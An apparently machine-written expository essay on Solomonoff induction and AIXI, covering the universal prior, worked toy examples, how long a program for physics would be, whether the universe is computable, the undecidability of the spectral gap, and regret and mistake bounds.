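# Solomonoff induction over all possible physical theories: what happens when the true world is missing, and what the computation costs

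## What is an ideal reasoner that considers every possible physics?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It describes a reasoner that starts with every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in. A program can be a rule for continuing a sequence of numbers, or a whole physics, including its laws, its initial state, and an observer's location within it. A reasoner that held all such programs would in effect consider every possible physics at once, and would do science by finding out which ones keep predicting what it observes.

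The strongest results about this reasoner assume that the true world is among its hypotheses, which statisticians call realizability, and that the reasoner has unlimited computing power. Both assumptions are doubtful for a reasoner that is itself a small part of a universe.

### Predicting a growing string

The reasoner receives observations one at a time and records them as a string of symbols, most simply 0s and 1s. Given the string so far, it must assign a probability to each possible next symbol. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) calls any precise rule for doing this a predictor. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that most other inductive problems, such as classification and regression, can be rephrased in this form. For example, tomorrow's weather or the color of the next raven can be treated as the next symbol of a string.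 For a reasoner trying to explain the universe, the string is the full record of its senses.

A hypothesis here is anything that assigns a probability to every possible string of observations. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half on each toss, whatever came before. The hypothesis that a deck of cards is in a particular order gives one card probability one of coming next and every other card zero. Rathmanner and Hutter call hypotheses like these complete. "All ravens are black" is only a partial hypothesis, because it is true in many possible worlds, in which an observer would see different things next. Much of what physicists call a theory is also partial. Newton's laws don't predict tonight's sky without the positions and velocities of the planets and the location of the telescope, all of which a complete physical hypothesis would include.

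The reasoner begins with a hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses to which it gives more than zero probability before it has seen anything. Write w(h) for the starting weight of hypothesis h, its prior, and h(x) for the probability that h gives to the string x. The reasoner's own probability for x is the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x), summed over every h in the class.

This average is the mixture. Bayes' rule then yields the posterior, the weight of h once the reasoner has seen x:

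w(h | x) = w(h) · h(x) / ξ(x).

The probability that the next symbol is a equals ξ(xa) / ξ(x), where xa is x followed by a. This equals the average of the hypotheses' predictions for a, weighted by their posterior weights. The reasoner can therefore update after each symbol by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that symbol, then rescaling the weights to sum to one.

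The ideal reasoner never has to choose a single hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that good prediction does not require identifying the correct one. However, a hypothesis that starts with zero weight can never gain any, because updating multiplies its existing weight.

### The Solomonoff prior

Bayes' rule does not specify which hypotheses to include or how much weight each should start with. Solomonoff took his answer to both questions from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is written on their input tape. The description serves as a program, and the universal machine is in effect an ordinary computer with unlimited memory.

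Now feed such a machine with noise. Flip a fair coin for every cell of the input tape, write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the machine run. Most tapes produce nothing of interest. But any particular program of n bits stands at the beginning of the tape with probability 2 to the power of minus n, and when it does, the machine runs it. The Solomonoff prior gives to each string x the probability that the output of this noise-fed machine begins with x:

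M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that removing any bits from the program's end would stop it from producing x. This restriction keeps the sum from counting the same program many times with different padding. Programs can approximate M from below but cannot compute it exactly.

Each additional bit halves a program's weight. Coin flips make all tapes of a given length equally likely, so the preference for simplicity isn't a separate assumption; short programs get more weight because more tapes begin with them. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, reaches the same weights by counting. There are 2 to the power of N possible explanations N bits long,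 so any particular long one must get less weight. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the predictor's success. He shows that sources of noise other than a fair coin can produce exactly the same family of priors, without the neat link between weight and length. In his view the predictor succeeds because the mixture includes every computable rival. That seems right as an account of the proofs, although any prior over infinitely many programs must give very little weight to nearly all the long ones to keep the total finite.

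Programs are deterministic, but they can still describe a physics that may not be. In its usual reading, quantum mechanics contains events that nothing determines in advance. The coin flips can also supply this randomness, as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in *Embedded World-Models*, a 2018 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The first bits on the tape can instruct the machine to treat the remaining bits as a source of randomness. A program for a radioactive sample would then consist of a short decay law, followed by as many random bits as the sample's history uses up.

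The same prior can be described as a mixture of deterministic programs, each with the outcomes of any seemingly random events written into it, or as a mixture of laws that may involve chance. In the second description, each law has a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two descriptions agree up to a constant factor. This is roughly because every law involving chance is an average over deterministic histories, just as being 60% sure that a cat is behind the left of two doors is an average over two definite situations.

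Each universal machine has its own Solomonoff prior, and a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so for two given machines, the lengths of the shortest programs for any string differ by at most a constant. Sterkenburg warns that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because for a given string one can choose the two machines to make the difference as large as one likes.

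### Three small universes

A toy machine that recognizes only three programs illustrates the arithmetic. The program 00 produces universe A by printing 1 forever. The program 010 produces universe B by copying the rest of the input tape to the output. Since the tape holds coin flips, universe B is a fair coin. The program 01100 produces universe C by printing 110 over and over. The programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, so a random tape begins with them with probability 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The remaining 19/32 of tapes do nothing. Excluding them gives starting weights of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13.

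Suppose the reasoner observes 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Seen so far | Weight of A (always 1) | Weight of B (fair coin) | Weight of C (110 repeated) | Probability the mixture had given to the newest bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.615 | 0.308 | 0.077 | |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.846 |
| 11 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.909 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.150 |
| 1101 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.833 |

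Universes A and C gave the first bit probability 1 of being a 1, and B gave it one half. The weights 8, 4 and 1 (in thirteenths) therefore become 8, 2 and 1, and dividing by their sum of 11 gives the second row. The next 1 changes the weights in the same way. A gave the 0 that follows no probability, so A's weight falls to zero and stays there. C started with the least weight and now has the most. For the fifth bit, C predicts a 1 and B gives it probability one half, so the mixture's probability of a 1 is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

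We can check the result using the noisy tape. Coin flips can make this machine print 1101 in two ways. Either the tape begins with 01100, which has probability 1/32, or it begins with 010 followed by 1101, which takes seven bits and has probability 1/128. The total is 5/128. Dividing by 13/32 to exclude the useless tapes, as before, gives 5/52, or about 0.096, which is also the product of the four numbers in the last column. The tape also shows why B falls behind C. B uses one more coin flip for every observation, while C needs no more after its first five, so B's weight halves relative to C's each time.

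Comparing predictors requires a penalty for bad predictions. The usual choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. The loss is zero if the predictor gave what happened a probability of one, one bit if it gave one half, and infinite if it gave zero. Over the four observations, the mixture loses 0.24, 0.14, 2.74 and 0.26 bits, about 3.38 in total. C loses nothing, B loses 4 bits, and A's loss becomes infinite at the third observation.

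Regret is the reasoner's total loss minus a rival's total loss on the same observations. The mixture's regret against C is 3.38 bits. Its regret against B, the fair coin, is about −0.62 bits, so it has done better than B. The mixture always gives a string at least a thirteenth of the probability that C gives it, so its regret against C can never exceed the base-2 logarithm of 13, or 3.70 bits, however long the string becomes.

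### Why study a reasoner that nobody can build

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent by adding a rule for choosing actions, and called the result AIXI. In the version that Soares sets out, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation that includes a numerical reward. The hypotheses are now programs that compute the next observation from the list of past actions. AIXI starts with the Solomonoff weights on these programs and updates them to fit what it has observed. It then works out the expected reward of every possible sequence of a fixed number of actions and performs the first action of the best sequence.

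Nobody can run AIXI or Solomonoff's predictor. Solomonoff argued in a 1997 paper, quoted by Rathmanner and Hutter, that the prior can still serve as "a kind of 'Gold standard'" against which to measure methods that people can use. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with chess. Searching every line of play to the end of the game would yield perfect moves but take far too much computation. Programs that search a small part of the tree and estimate the rest were still good enough by 1997 to beat the world champion. Solomonoff held the same view in 2009, writing in an abstract included in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction".

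Demski and Garrabrant defend the study of AIXI on different grounds in their MIRI essay. They imagine a programmer who complains that a theorist's abstract model needs far too much computation to run. The theorist answers that the model is there to help one understand something that will also appear in systems that need less computation. But Demski and Garrabrant add that an idealization can leave out the thing one wanted to understand. They think AIXI does so for reasoners inside the world, because it gets its results by being much bigger than the environment it learns about.

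The theorist's defence is stronger than the gold-standard defence. Sterkenburg objects to the latter because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of the Solomonoff prior for some choice of universal machine, so "approximate it" is almost empty advice. Any computable approximation also loses the property that made the ideal attractive, its success on every computable pattern. The chess comparison does not fully answer this objection, because everyone agrees on the one game tree that chess programs approximate. The theorist's defence avoids the objection because it requires no approximation, only an ideal case clear enough to show which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

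### Two senses of realizability

The MIRI essay defines realizability as the assumption that the prior gives some probability to the true environment, the one that generates the observations. Any positive probability is enough, even 2 to the power of minus a million. Game theorists call the same property a grain of truth. It is much harder to satisfy in games, because the environment includes other players who are also reasoning.

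The definition of realizability is ambiguous, which causes trouble. In the predictive sense, it means that some hypothesis in the class gives the right probabilities for the observations. In the descriptive sense, it means that some hypothesis correctly describes the world behind the observations, including its laws and contents.

The toy universes show how realizability can hold in the predictive sense but fail in the descriptive sense. In a universe D, a wheel with the marks 1, 1 and 0 painted on its rim turns behind a screen, and the reasoner sees only the mark that passes a slit. D's program is 7 bits long and produces 110110… forever, exactly as C does. If both are in the class, every observation multiplies their weights by the same factor, so C is always four times as heavy as D. Now suppose that D is the truth and the class contains only A, B and C. The reasoner will come to predict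 as well as anyone could, but none of its hypotheses will contain a wheel. This mistake does not affect its log loss. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center and added epicycles until they predicted the planets' positions correctly were in a rather similar situation.

A correct description can also fail to deliver predictions. A program with the right laws and initial state gives no probabilities for what an observer will see unless it also specifies where the observer is. A reasoner might also have the right program but be unable to run it. The MIRI essay describes an agent that is certain which mathematical object its universe is but uncertain about most of what follows from that. Neither problem can arise when hypotheses are complete and computation is unlimited. The descriptive sense is then the more demanding one, because a reasoner with the right world in its hypothesis class also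 has the right probabilities.

Writers on the subject switch between the descriptive and predictive senses. Rathmanner and Hutter describe universal induction as the search for "the true governing process behind our entire reality", which is a descriptive aim, but elsewhere they hold that only predictions matter for decisions, and their theorems are about predictions. Demski and Garrabrant argue in the MIRI essay that AIXI does not really assume a computable world, because its predictive loss stays within a fixed distance of every computable predictor's. Their argument is about prediction, and they say a reasoner may still be wrong about other things, including hidden variables and causal structure. So someone who says Solomonoff induction copes with an uncomputable universe and someone who replies that its hypotheses do not include such a universe may both be correct. Soares clearly means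 the descriptive sense when he writes that for an agent learning about the real world "the set of environments must contain reality", and then asks whether the set of all Turing machines contains our universe.

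## Can a complete theory of our universe be written as a program?

The toy universes were complete because their programs printed exactly what the reasoner saw. Real physical theories don't do this. The standard model of particle physics, which covers every known force except gravity, consists of equations and about twenty measured constants. Nobody can predict from these alone what a particular webcam will record tomorrow.

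Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, lists what a theory must specify before it yields predictions like that. The theory needs an initial state of the world and laws that turn each state into the next. If the laws leave anything to chance, it must also specify how the chance events turned out. Finally, it must give the observer's location and describe what the observer can perceive, which together form a rule for picking one observer's data out of the history of the world.

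Hutter splits a complete theory of the universe into two programs. A program q writes out the history of the universe as a string of bits, which he compares to the data file of a very detailed film. A program s reads this string and outputs the part that the observer sees. Many pairs of programs will reproduce the observer's past record exactly, and Hutter recommends predicting with the pair with the smallest total length, Length(q) + Length(s). A Solomonoff reasoner would keep all these pairs and weight each by about 2^(−total length).

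His example from astronomy shows how the two lengths trade off. In the Earth-centered system, q describes the planets' motions more or less as astronomers see them, so s can be short. Putting the Sun at the center simplifies q, but s must then convert the orbits into positions in the Earth's sky. If both systems predicted equally well, the Sun-centered one would be preferred only if it saved more bits in q than it added to s.

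### What a location costs

Hutter guesses that a program simulating the standard model plus gravity would take about ten pages of code, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). He thinks the shortest version might be a tenth as long. He offers these figures as rules of thumb and admits that the combined axioms are probably inconsistent. A complicated initial state would make the program longer.

Locating one person seems to take only 111 bits, less than a thousandth of the guess for the laws. If roughly 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun from a list sorted by age. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 more pick out one human among seven billion. Hutter concludes that theories of huge universes, in which humans occupy no special place, are worth the few extra bits needed to specify a location.

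I think this count leaves out the part that takes the most bits. To look up star number n, the program s must first recognize a star in a string of bits, and then a planet and a person. Coordinates avoid this problem, and it takes only about 370 bits to pick out one cubic millimeter and one millisecond from the history of the observable universe. But coordinates only specify a region of space. Bridging rules are still needed to turn the particles in that region into the numbers a camera stores or the signals in an optic nerve, and nobody has a good estimate of how long those rules are.

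### Programs that generate everything

If only the length of q mattered, the best theory of everything would be absurd. Hutter's extreme case is a program that counts in binary and joins the numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on into one string. Every finite string of bits appears somewhere in its output, including a complete record of our universe. The program is only a line or two long, and in a sense it describes our universe perfectly.

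It also predicts nothing. In the long run, every block of a given length appears equally often in this output, so an observer's past record is followed by a 0 as often as by a 1. To get a prediction, the observer must specify where our universe is in the output. The natural way is to give the number whose binary digits are the film, but that number is as long as the film, so the shortest q comes with a very long s.

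*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a different short program, one that runs all computable universes. It works through an alphabetical list of all programs, spending every second step on the first, every second remaining step on the next, and so on, so it eventually computes every time step of every computable universe. Schmidhuber assumes that time comes in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes each state. He ignores running time because creatures inside a universe can't notice how long the computer takes between time steps.

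Schmidhuber argues that computing every universe takes less information than computing just one. He writes histories in three symbols, so there are 3ⁿ histories of length n, but fewer than one in 59,049 of them has a program more than ten symbols shorter than the history. Specifying a typical history therefore takes about as many symbols as the history contains, while the program that computes every universe stays very short. He applies the same reasoning to quantum events. If every outcome happens in some universe, the program needs no extra information to specify which one occurred.

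This reduction in length disappears when Hutter also counts the bits an observer needs to specify their own universe, which they must do to make predictions. In Schmidhuber's collection, the observer specifies a universe by giving its program, so the total is a fixed number of bits longer than an ordinary theory of that universe. This is still far shorter than the total for a program that counts in binary, where the observer has to specify the universe's entire history.

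Hutter also considers observers who are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some large length L. Shorter programs account for more of the possibilities, just as they begin more of the random tapes, and Hutter shows that the resulting probabilities approach the Solomonoff prior as L grows. So if all computable universes exist and a reasoner doesn't know which one it is in, it makes the same predictions as a reasoner who is unsure of the laws of a single computable universe.

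### The falling apple

The length of the bridging rules matters in a dispute over how quickly an ideal reasoner could learn physics. In the 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still think Newton's theory more likely.

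A computational physicist who writes as titotal disagreed in the 2023 post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Newton's theory holds that masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows them moving side by side, with no visible pull between them. The attraction exists, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the reasoner must suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies out of view. A constant downward force would also explain the video, as would a camera aboard an accelerating spaceship. The evidence that favored Einstein's theory over Newton's came from tiny anomalies in Mercury's orbit and in the bending of starlight, which a webcam pointed at an apple would not detect. titotal also revealed that the post's pictures of an apple and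 some grass were generated by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

Some readers thought the post had confused two kinds of simplicity. Einstein's equations are short to write down even though a program that solves them is long and slow, and a reasoner who knows the relevant geometry well might find them no more complicated than Newton's. One reader guessed that general relativity and quantum field theory would together fit in a kilobyte of code, while a few images contain megabytes. Another answered that the laws account for few of the bits needed, because the reasoner must also infer a camera, a planet and an apple. A prior that penalizes every bit equally may therefore prefer more complicated laws if they come with simpler bridging rules. The first reader then suggested a megabyte for the bridging rules.

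We can use those guesses in the mixture calculation. The rival hypothesis is a "sprite" physics, in which colored patches slide down a screen with constant acceleration. We invented the sprite figures for illustration, and both columns omit details that both hypotheses would have to store, such as the speckles on the apple.

| Bits needed for | Sprite physics | Real physics |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 1,000 | 8,000 |
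| Rules linking the laws to pixels | 7,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 8,008,000 |

Real physics starts 8 million bits behind, and the laws account for only 7,000 of them. Each bit of log loss that it saves by predicting the pixels better reduces this deficit by one bit. If it predicts shadows and reflections well enough to save 1,000 bits per frame, it needs 8,000 frames to catch up, or about four and a half minutes of video at 30 frames per second. To catch up within three frames, it would have to save about 2.7 million bits per frame. An uncompressed frame from a basic webcam, 640 by 480 pixels with 24 bits each, contains about 7.4 million bits.

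So three frames can hold the necessary evidence, as the more optimistic readers said. titotal replies that these savings diminish quickly, because frame 21 contains little that the first 20 didn't. Another difficulty is that a good graphics program would also get the shadows and reflections right, without any theory of gravity beyond a constant downward acceleration, and it could achieve the same savings with simpler bridging rules.

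When we compare Newton's and Einstein's theories with each other, only the difference in the length of their laws matters, because they can share nearly all their bridging rules. The frames don't change the theories' relative weight, since both predict the same pixels. If Einstein's laws took 300 bits more than Newton's, his theory's weight would stay 2³⁰⁰ times smaller however long the apple fell. If they took fewer bits, his theory would have the larger weight from the start.

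Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true of Solomonoff's reasoner, which gives general relativity some weight before it observes anything. The claim is interesting only if it means that the theory would have substantial weight, and I think titotal has the better case that three frames of an apple wouldn't be enough for that. The replies do show, however, that the length of the equations isn't the obstacle.

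### Is our universe computable?

All this assumes that some program generates our universe. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) treats the existence of such a program as an open question. This assumption is usually called the physical Church–Turing thesis. The original Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. The physical version is that a computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical process to any desired precision. A weaker physical version is only that nobody can build a device that computes more than a Turing machine can. It could be true even if nature contained uncomputable processes, as long as nobody could harness them. Neither physical version is a theorem. The main evidence for them is that physicists can write programs to approximate the theories they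 have, and that the best-known designs for a more powerful machine require something like infinite precision or infinitely many steps in a finite time.

Physical theories use real numbers for masses, distances and times, and nearly all real numbers have digits that no program can generate, because there are far more real numbers than programs. If a constant of nature were such a number, no finite program would contain the exact laws. But observers measure only to finite accuracy, and Hutter points out that n observations typically determine a constant to an accuracy of about 1/√n. A theory therefore needs only about ½ log₂ n bits for each constant. After a million observations, that is 10 bits per constant, or 200 bits for the twenty constants of the standard model.

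The initial state is harder to truncate. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every second, forecasting ten seconds further requires ten more bits of the starting value. An initial position with uncomputable digits would therefore keep adding new information to what the observer sees, and in practice the reasoner could treat it as a source of random bits.

Hutter argues more broadly that continuous space poses no problem. One can list all the points with rational coordinates and record whether there is a particle at each, which gives a single infinite string that describes the whole universe. This shows that a string can describe a continuous world, but there are infinite strings that no program can print, and Hutter has to assume separately that ours isn't one of them.

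Quantum randomness is less of a threat, since a hypothesis only has to supply probabilities. Hutter adds a third term to the length of such a theory, its total log loss on everything observed. If a Geiger counter has a one in ten chance of clicking each second, recording its history takes about 0.47 bits per second, or 40,500 bits per day. Within four days, the record of this single counter takes as many bits as Hutter's guess for all the laws of physics. Theories that assign the same probabilities have the same log loss, so this term cancels when the reasoner compares them.

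The noise might not be truly random. The first 28 binary digits of π look like coin flips, and a reasoner that treated them as coin flips would need 28 bits to encode them. A program for π is longer than that, but it needs no extra bits to produce the next million digits. Schmidhuber suggests that a short program might likewise generate quantum events, and Hutter agrees that finding it would be an enormous improvement on current theories. Neither offers evidence that it exists. Failing to find it wouldn't show that it doesn't exist, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data.

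### Uncomputable waves and undecidable materials

Mathematicians have found equations much like those of real physics that produce uncomputable results. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions can turn a computable starting wave into an uncomputable one. If a wave starts from rest, its height at a point one unit of time later is the average of the starting height plus its outward slope over a sphere of radius one around the point. Pour-El and Richards used the fact that programs can compute some functions to any precision even though no program can compute their slopes, because ever smaller wrinkles can make the slope unpredictable without much affecting the height.

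The example needs a starting wave with arbitrarily fine wrinkles. If a program can compute the starting wave's slope as well as its height, the formula makes the later wave computable too. Pour-El and Richards also showed that the equation preserves computability if the difference between two waves is measured by its energy instead of by the largest gap in height. Their theorem shows that familiar equations don't always preserve computability, but it doesn't provide a way to prepare such a wave or an instrument precise enough to read the answer.

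A result about quantum materials seems more threatening. The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference in energy between its ground state, which has the lowest energy, and the next level up. Physicists call a material gapped if the gap stays above some fixed size as the sample grows without limit, and gapless if the levels above the ground state merge into a continuum. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can determine for every material whether it is gapped or gapless, even given a complete description of the forces between neighboring particles.

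For each whole number n, the proof constructs a material, a square grid of particles with forces chosen so that the ground state encodes the entire history of a universal Turing machine running on input n. A tiling pattern that never repeats divides the grid into squares of ever larger sizes, so copies of the machine have more and more room to run. Reaching the halting state adds a little energy. If the machine halts on n, every square large enough for it to finish adds this energy, and the number of such squares grows with the grid. The total lifts these states far above a separate state of zero energy, which leaves a gap of at least 1. If the machine never halts, the material is gapless. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every input whether a universal machine halts, so no program can decide for every n whether the material has a gap.

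None of this makes a finite experiment uncomputable. The energy levels of a grid with L particles on each side are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix with d^(L²) rows, where d is the number of basic states of one particle. Given enough time, a program can compute them to any precision for any L. The undecidable question is about all grid sizes at once, and experiments can test only finitely many of them.

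The result does limit what physicists can infer from small samples. Cubitt and colleagues note that some of their materials look gapless until the grid reaches a certain size, when a gap suddenly appears, and no general method can calculate that size from the forces. A physicist who extrapolates may therefore be badly wrong. But a program that simulates the universe computes the behavior of the actual sample rather than extrapolating, so a reasoner with the right program and unlimited time would predict every measurement on that sample correctly.

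Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial and say they don't know whether the result survives small changes to the forces. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, studied a later version of the result, in which the particles form a one-dimensional chain, and found that an arbitrarily small change can destroy the undecidability. In the chain, special marker particles divide the line into segments, each with room for a computation. The energy that favors a segment shrinks extremely fast with its length, and for five particles it is already below one part in a billion. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia add a tiny energy penalty ε to every marker. Beyond a certain length, the penalty exceeds the energy that favors the segment, so a program only needs to check chains up to a fixed size to decide whether the material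 has a gap. They prove this for one family of chains and one kind of disturbance, so the two-dimensional result may be more stable. Still, no real material has perfectly tuned forces, so it is doubtful that anyone will find the undecidable chains in nature.

### The claim that the universe is not an algorithm

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from results like these, that the universe can't be a simulation. They treat the final theory of physics as a formal system, with finitely many axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, if such a system is consistent and can express arithmetic, it can't prove some true statements in its own language. Faizal and colleagues take some of these statements to be facts about the physical world, such as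 the detailed states of black holes, so they infer that a complete theory needs a "truth predicate" from outside the system, which certifies truths that no algorithm can derive. A simulation couldn't supply this, they argue, because every simulation runs an algorithm.

In a short independent note, *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that they confuse proving things about a system with running it. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, yet any home computer can work out the next step. Showing that our universe can't be simulated would require a physical process whose next step depended on the answer to an undecidable question. Redden says nobody has shown that such a process is physically possible. He bases this partly on the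 Church–Turing thesis, which is circular because the dispute is about whether nature obeys that thesis, but his main objection doesn't depend on the thesis.

I think the objection succeeds, and the argument has other weaknesses. Faizal and colleagues define truth in their system as truth about the natural numbers, so Gödel's theorem gives them unprovable statements of arithmetic. They assert, but don't derive, that these statements correspond to facts about black holes. They also misstate a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, claiming that a formal system can't decide any sentence above a certain complexity. A sentence saying that a random billion-digit number equals itself is as complex as the number, yet its proof takes one line. Chaitin showed that a formal system can't prove, of any particular string, that its complexity exceeds a certain bound. Finally, their argument that the universe can't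 be simulated assumes that the universe needs a truth predicate in order to run. Undecidable questions about infinite materials give no reason to think that it does.

The universe may still be uncomputable for some other reason, but observers would find that hard to establish. A program can list any finite set of observations, so no such set rules out every program. Suppose someone found a box that answered whether any given program halts. They could confirm a "yes" by running the program until it stopped, but they could never finish confirming a "no" that way. A Solomonoff reasoner watching the box would have no hypothesis that described it correctly, but its loss would still exceed that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount.

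## What is guaranteed if the true world is among the hypotheses, and what survives if it is not?

The claim about the halting box, that no computable predictor could beat the reasoner by more than a fixed amount, follows from one inequality. The same inequality yields much stronger guarantees when the hypothesis class contains the true world. For any string x and any hypothesis h in the class,

ξ(x) = w(h) · h(x) + the terms for all the other hypotheses

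ξ(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x).

The second line follows from the first because the other terms, each a weight times a probability, can't be negative. This property is called dominance. Under the Solomonoff prior, the mixture gives every string at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that a 1,000-bit program gives it. For laws that involve chance, this holds only up to a constant factor, which adds a fixed number of bits to each bound below.

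### Learning a true theory of 1,000 bits

Suppose a deterministic program of 1,000 bits generates the observations, and the reasoner always guesses the symbol it considers more probable. When it guesses wrong, the symbol that occurred had a probability of at most one half, so each wrong guess at least halves the mixture's probability for the whole string. By dominance, that probability never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the reasoner can guess wrong at most 1,000 times, however long the string becomes. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives this argument for any mixture that dominates the truth. For the invented figure of 8,008,000 bits for real physics and its bridging rules, the limit would be about eight million wrong guesses, slightly more than the number of bits in one webcam frame.

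The argument limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) considers a reasoner that has seen only 1s, such as a record of daily sunrises. The probability it gives to a 0 on day n is roughly 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. It therefore gives a 0 a higher probability on day 1,048,576, which has a short program because it is 2²⁰, than on an ordinary day nearby. There are infinitely many such simple numbers, so the reasoner's confidence in another 1 doesn't rise smoothly, although the probabilities it gives to a 0 add up to a finite total over all days.

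The limit can also be far too high. Hutter gives the example of a camera that keeps sending the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe, so the limit allows a million mistakes. But once the reasoner has seen the picture, the rule "send it again" is very short. Hutter shows that the number of mistakes still to come depends mainly on how much information the rule adds to what the reasoner has already seen.

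If the true law involves chance, even someone who knew it would often guess wrong, so we compare the reasoner's probabilities with the true ones. Let μ be the true law. Each new symbol a multiplies the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) by ξ(a | x)/μ(a | x). The average of this factor, weighted by the true probabilities, is at most Σ ξ(a | x), which is at most 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who plays a fair or unfavorable game and can't go into debt. By a standard theorem, such wealth settles at some limit with probability 1. By dominance, the ratio never drops below w(μ), so the limit can't be zero. If the ratio settles at a positive number, the factors that change it must approach 1, which means that the probabilities the reasoner gives to what happens approach the true ones. This fails on some strings, but the true law gives them a total probability of zero.

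In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result, known as the merging of opinions, which covers questions about the whole infinite future as well as the next symbol. It requires the reasoner to give nonzero probability to every event that has nonzero probability under the true law, and dominance ensures this.

The color of ravens shows why this requirement matters. A traditional Bayesian might treat each raven as a random draw and consider every possible fraction of black ravens equally likely. After n black ravens, Hutter calculates, this Bayesian gives probability (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) to the next k all being black. After 1,000 black ravens, that is about one half for the next 1,000. The probability that every future raven will be black stays at zero however many black ravens appear, because the prior is spread over a continuum and gives no weight to exactly 100%. The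 Solomonoff prior gives positive weight to the program that prints "black" forever. If all ravens are black, the reasoner's probability for that claim approaches 1.

Dominance also limits the total error. It implies that the natural logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) is never more than ln(1/w(μ)), which for a 1,000-bit law is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term for each observation, and each term is at least the squared difference between the reasoner's probability of a 1 and the true probability. The expected total of the squared errors over an infinite future is therefore at most about 693. Solomonoff published a bound of this kind in 1978, and Hutter derives a version with a slightly stricter measure of error.

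An error of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the total, so the reasoner should expect to be off by that much or more at most 69,300 times. At one observation per second, those errors would add up to about 19 hours, though not necessarily the first 19. Leike also bounds the number of wrong guesses. If someone who knew the law would have a one-in-ten chance of guessing wrong at every step, the reasoner should expect to make at most about 1,733 more wrong guesses than that person, however long they both keep guessing.

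### A bound that needs no true hypothesis

All these results assume that μ generates the observations and is also in the class. Comparing the reasoner's log loss with a rival's requires only that the rival be in the class. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides of the dominance inequality gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ h(x) − log₂ w(h).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of h. The regret against h is therefore at most −log₂ w(h), or 1,000 bits for a 1,000-bit program. The proof uses no expected value and no assumption about where x came from, so the bound holds for every string. After a million observations, it amounts to a thousandth of a bit per observation. During the first 1,000 binary observations, it guarantees nothing useful, because a predictor that always assigns probability one half to each outcome also loses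 at most 1,000 bits.

This result suggests thinking of the hypotheses as experts, as Demski and Garrabrant do in the MIRI essay. The prior weight is how much the reasoner trusts an expert at first, and Bayes' rule increases its trust in an expert whose predictions were better than its own. Sterkenburg shows that averaging over possible worlds and pooling the forecasts of experts are the same calculation. A hypothesis might then be a weather service's forecasting routine or a physicist's entire procedure for getting from data to predictions, and it doesn't have to describe a universe.

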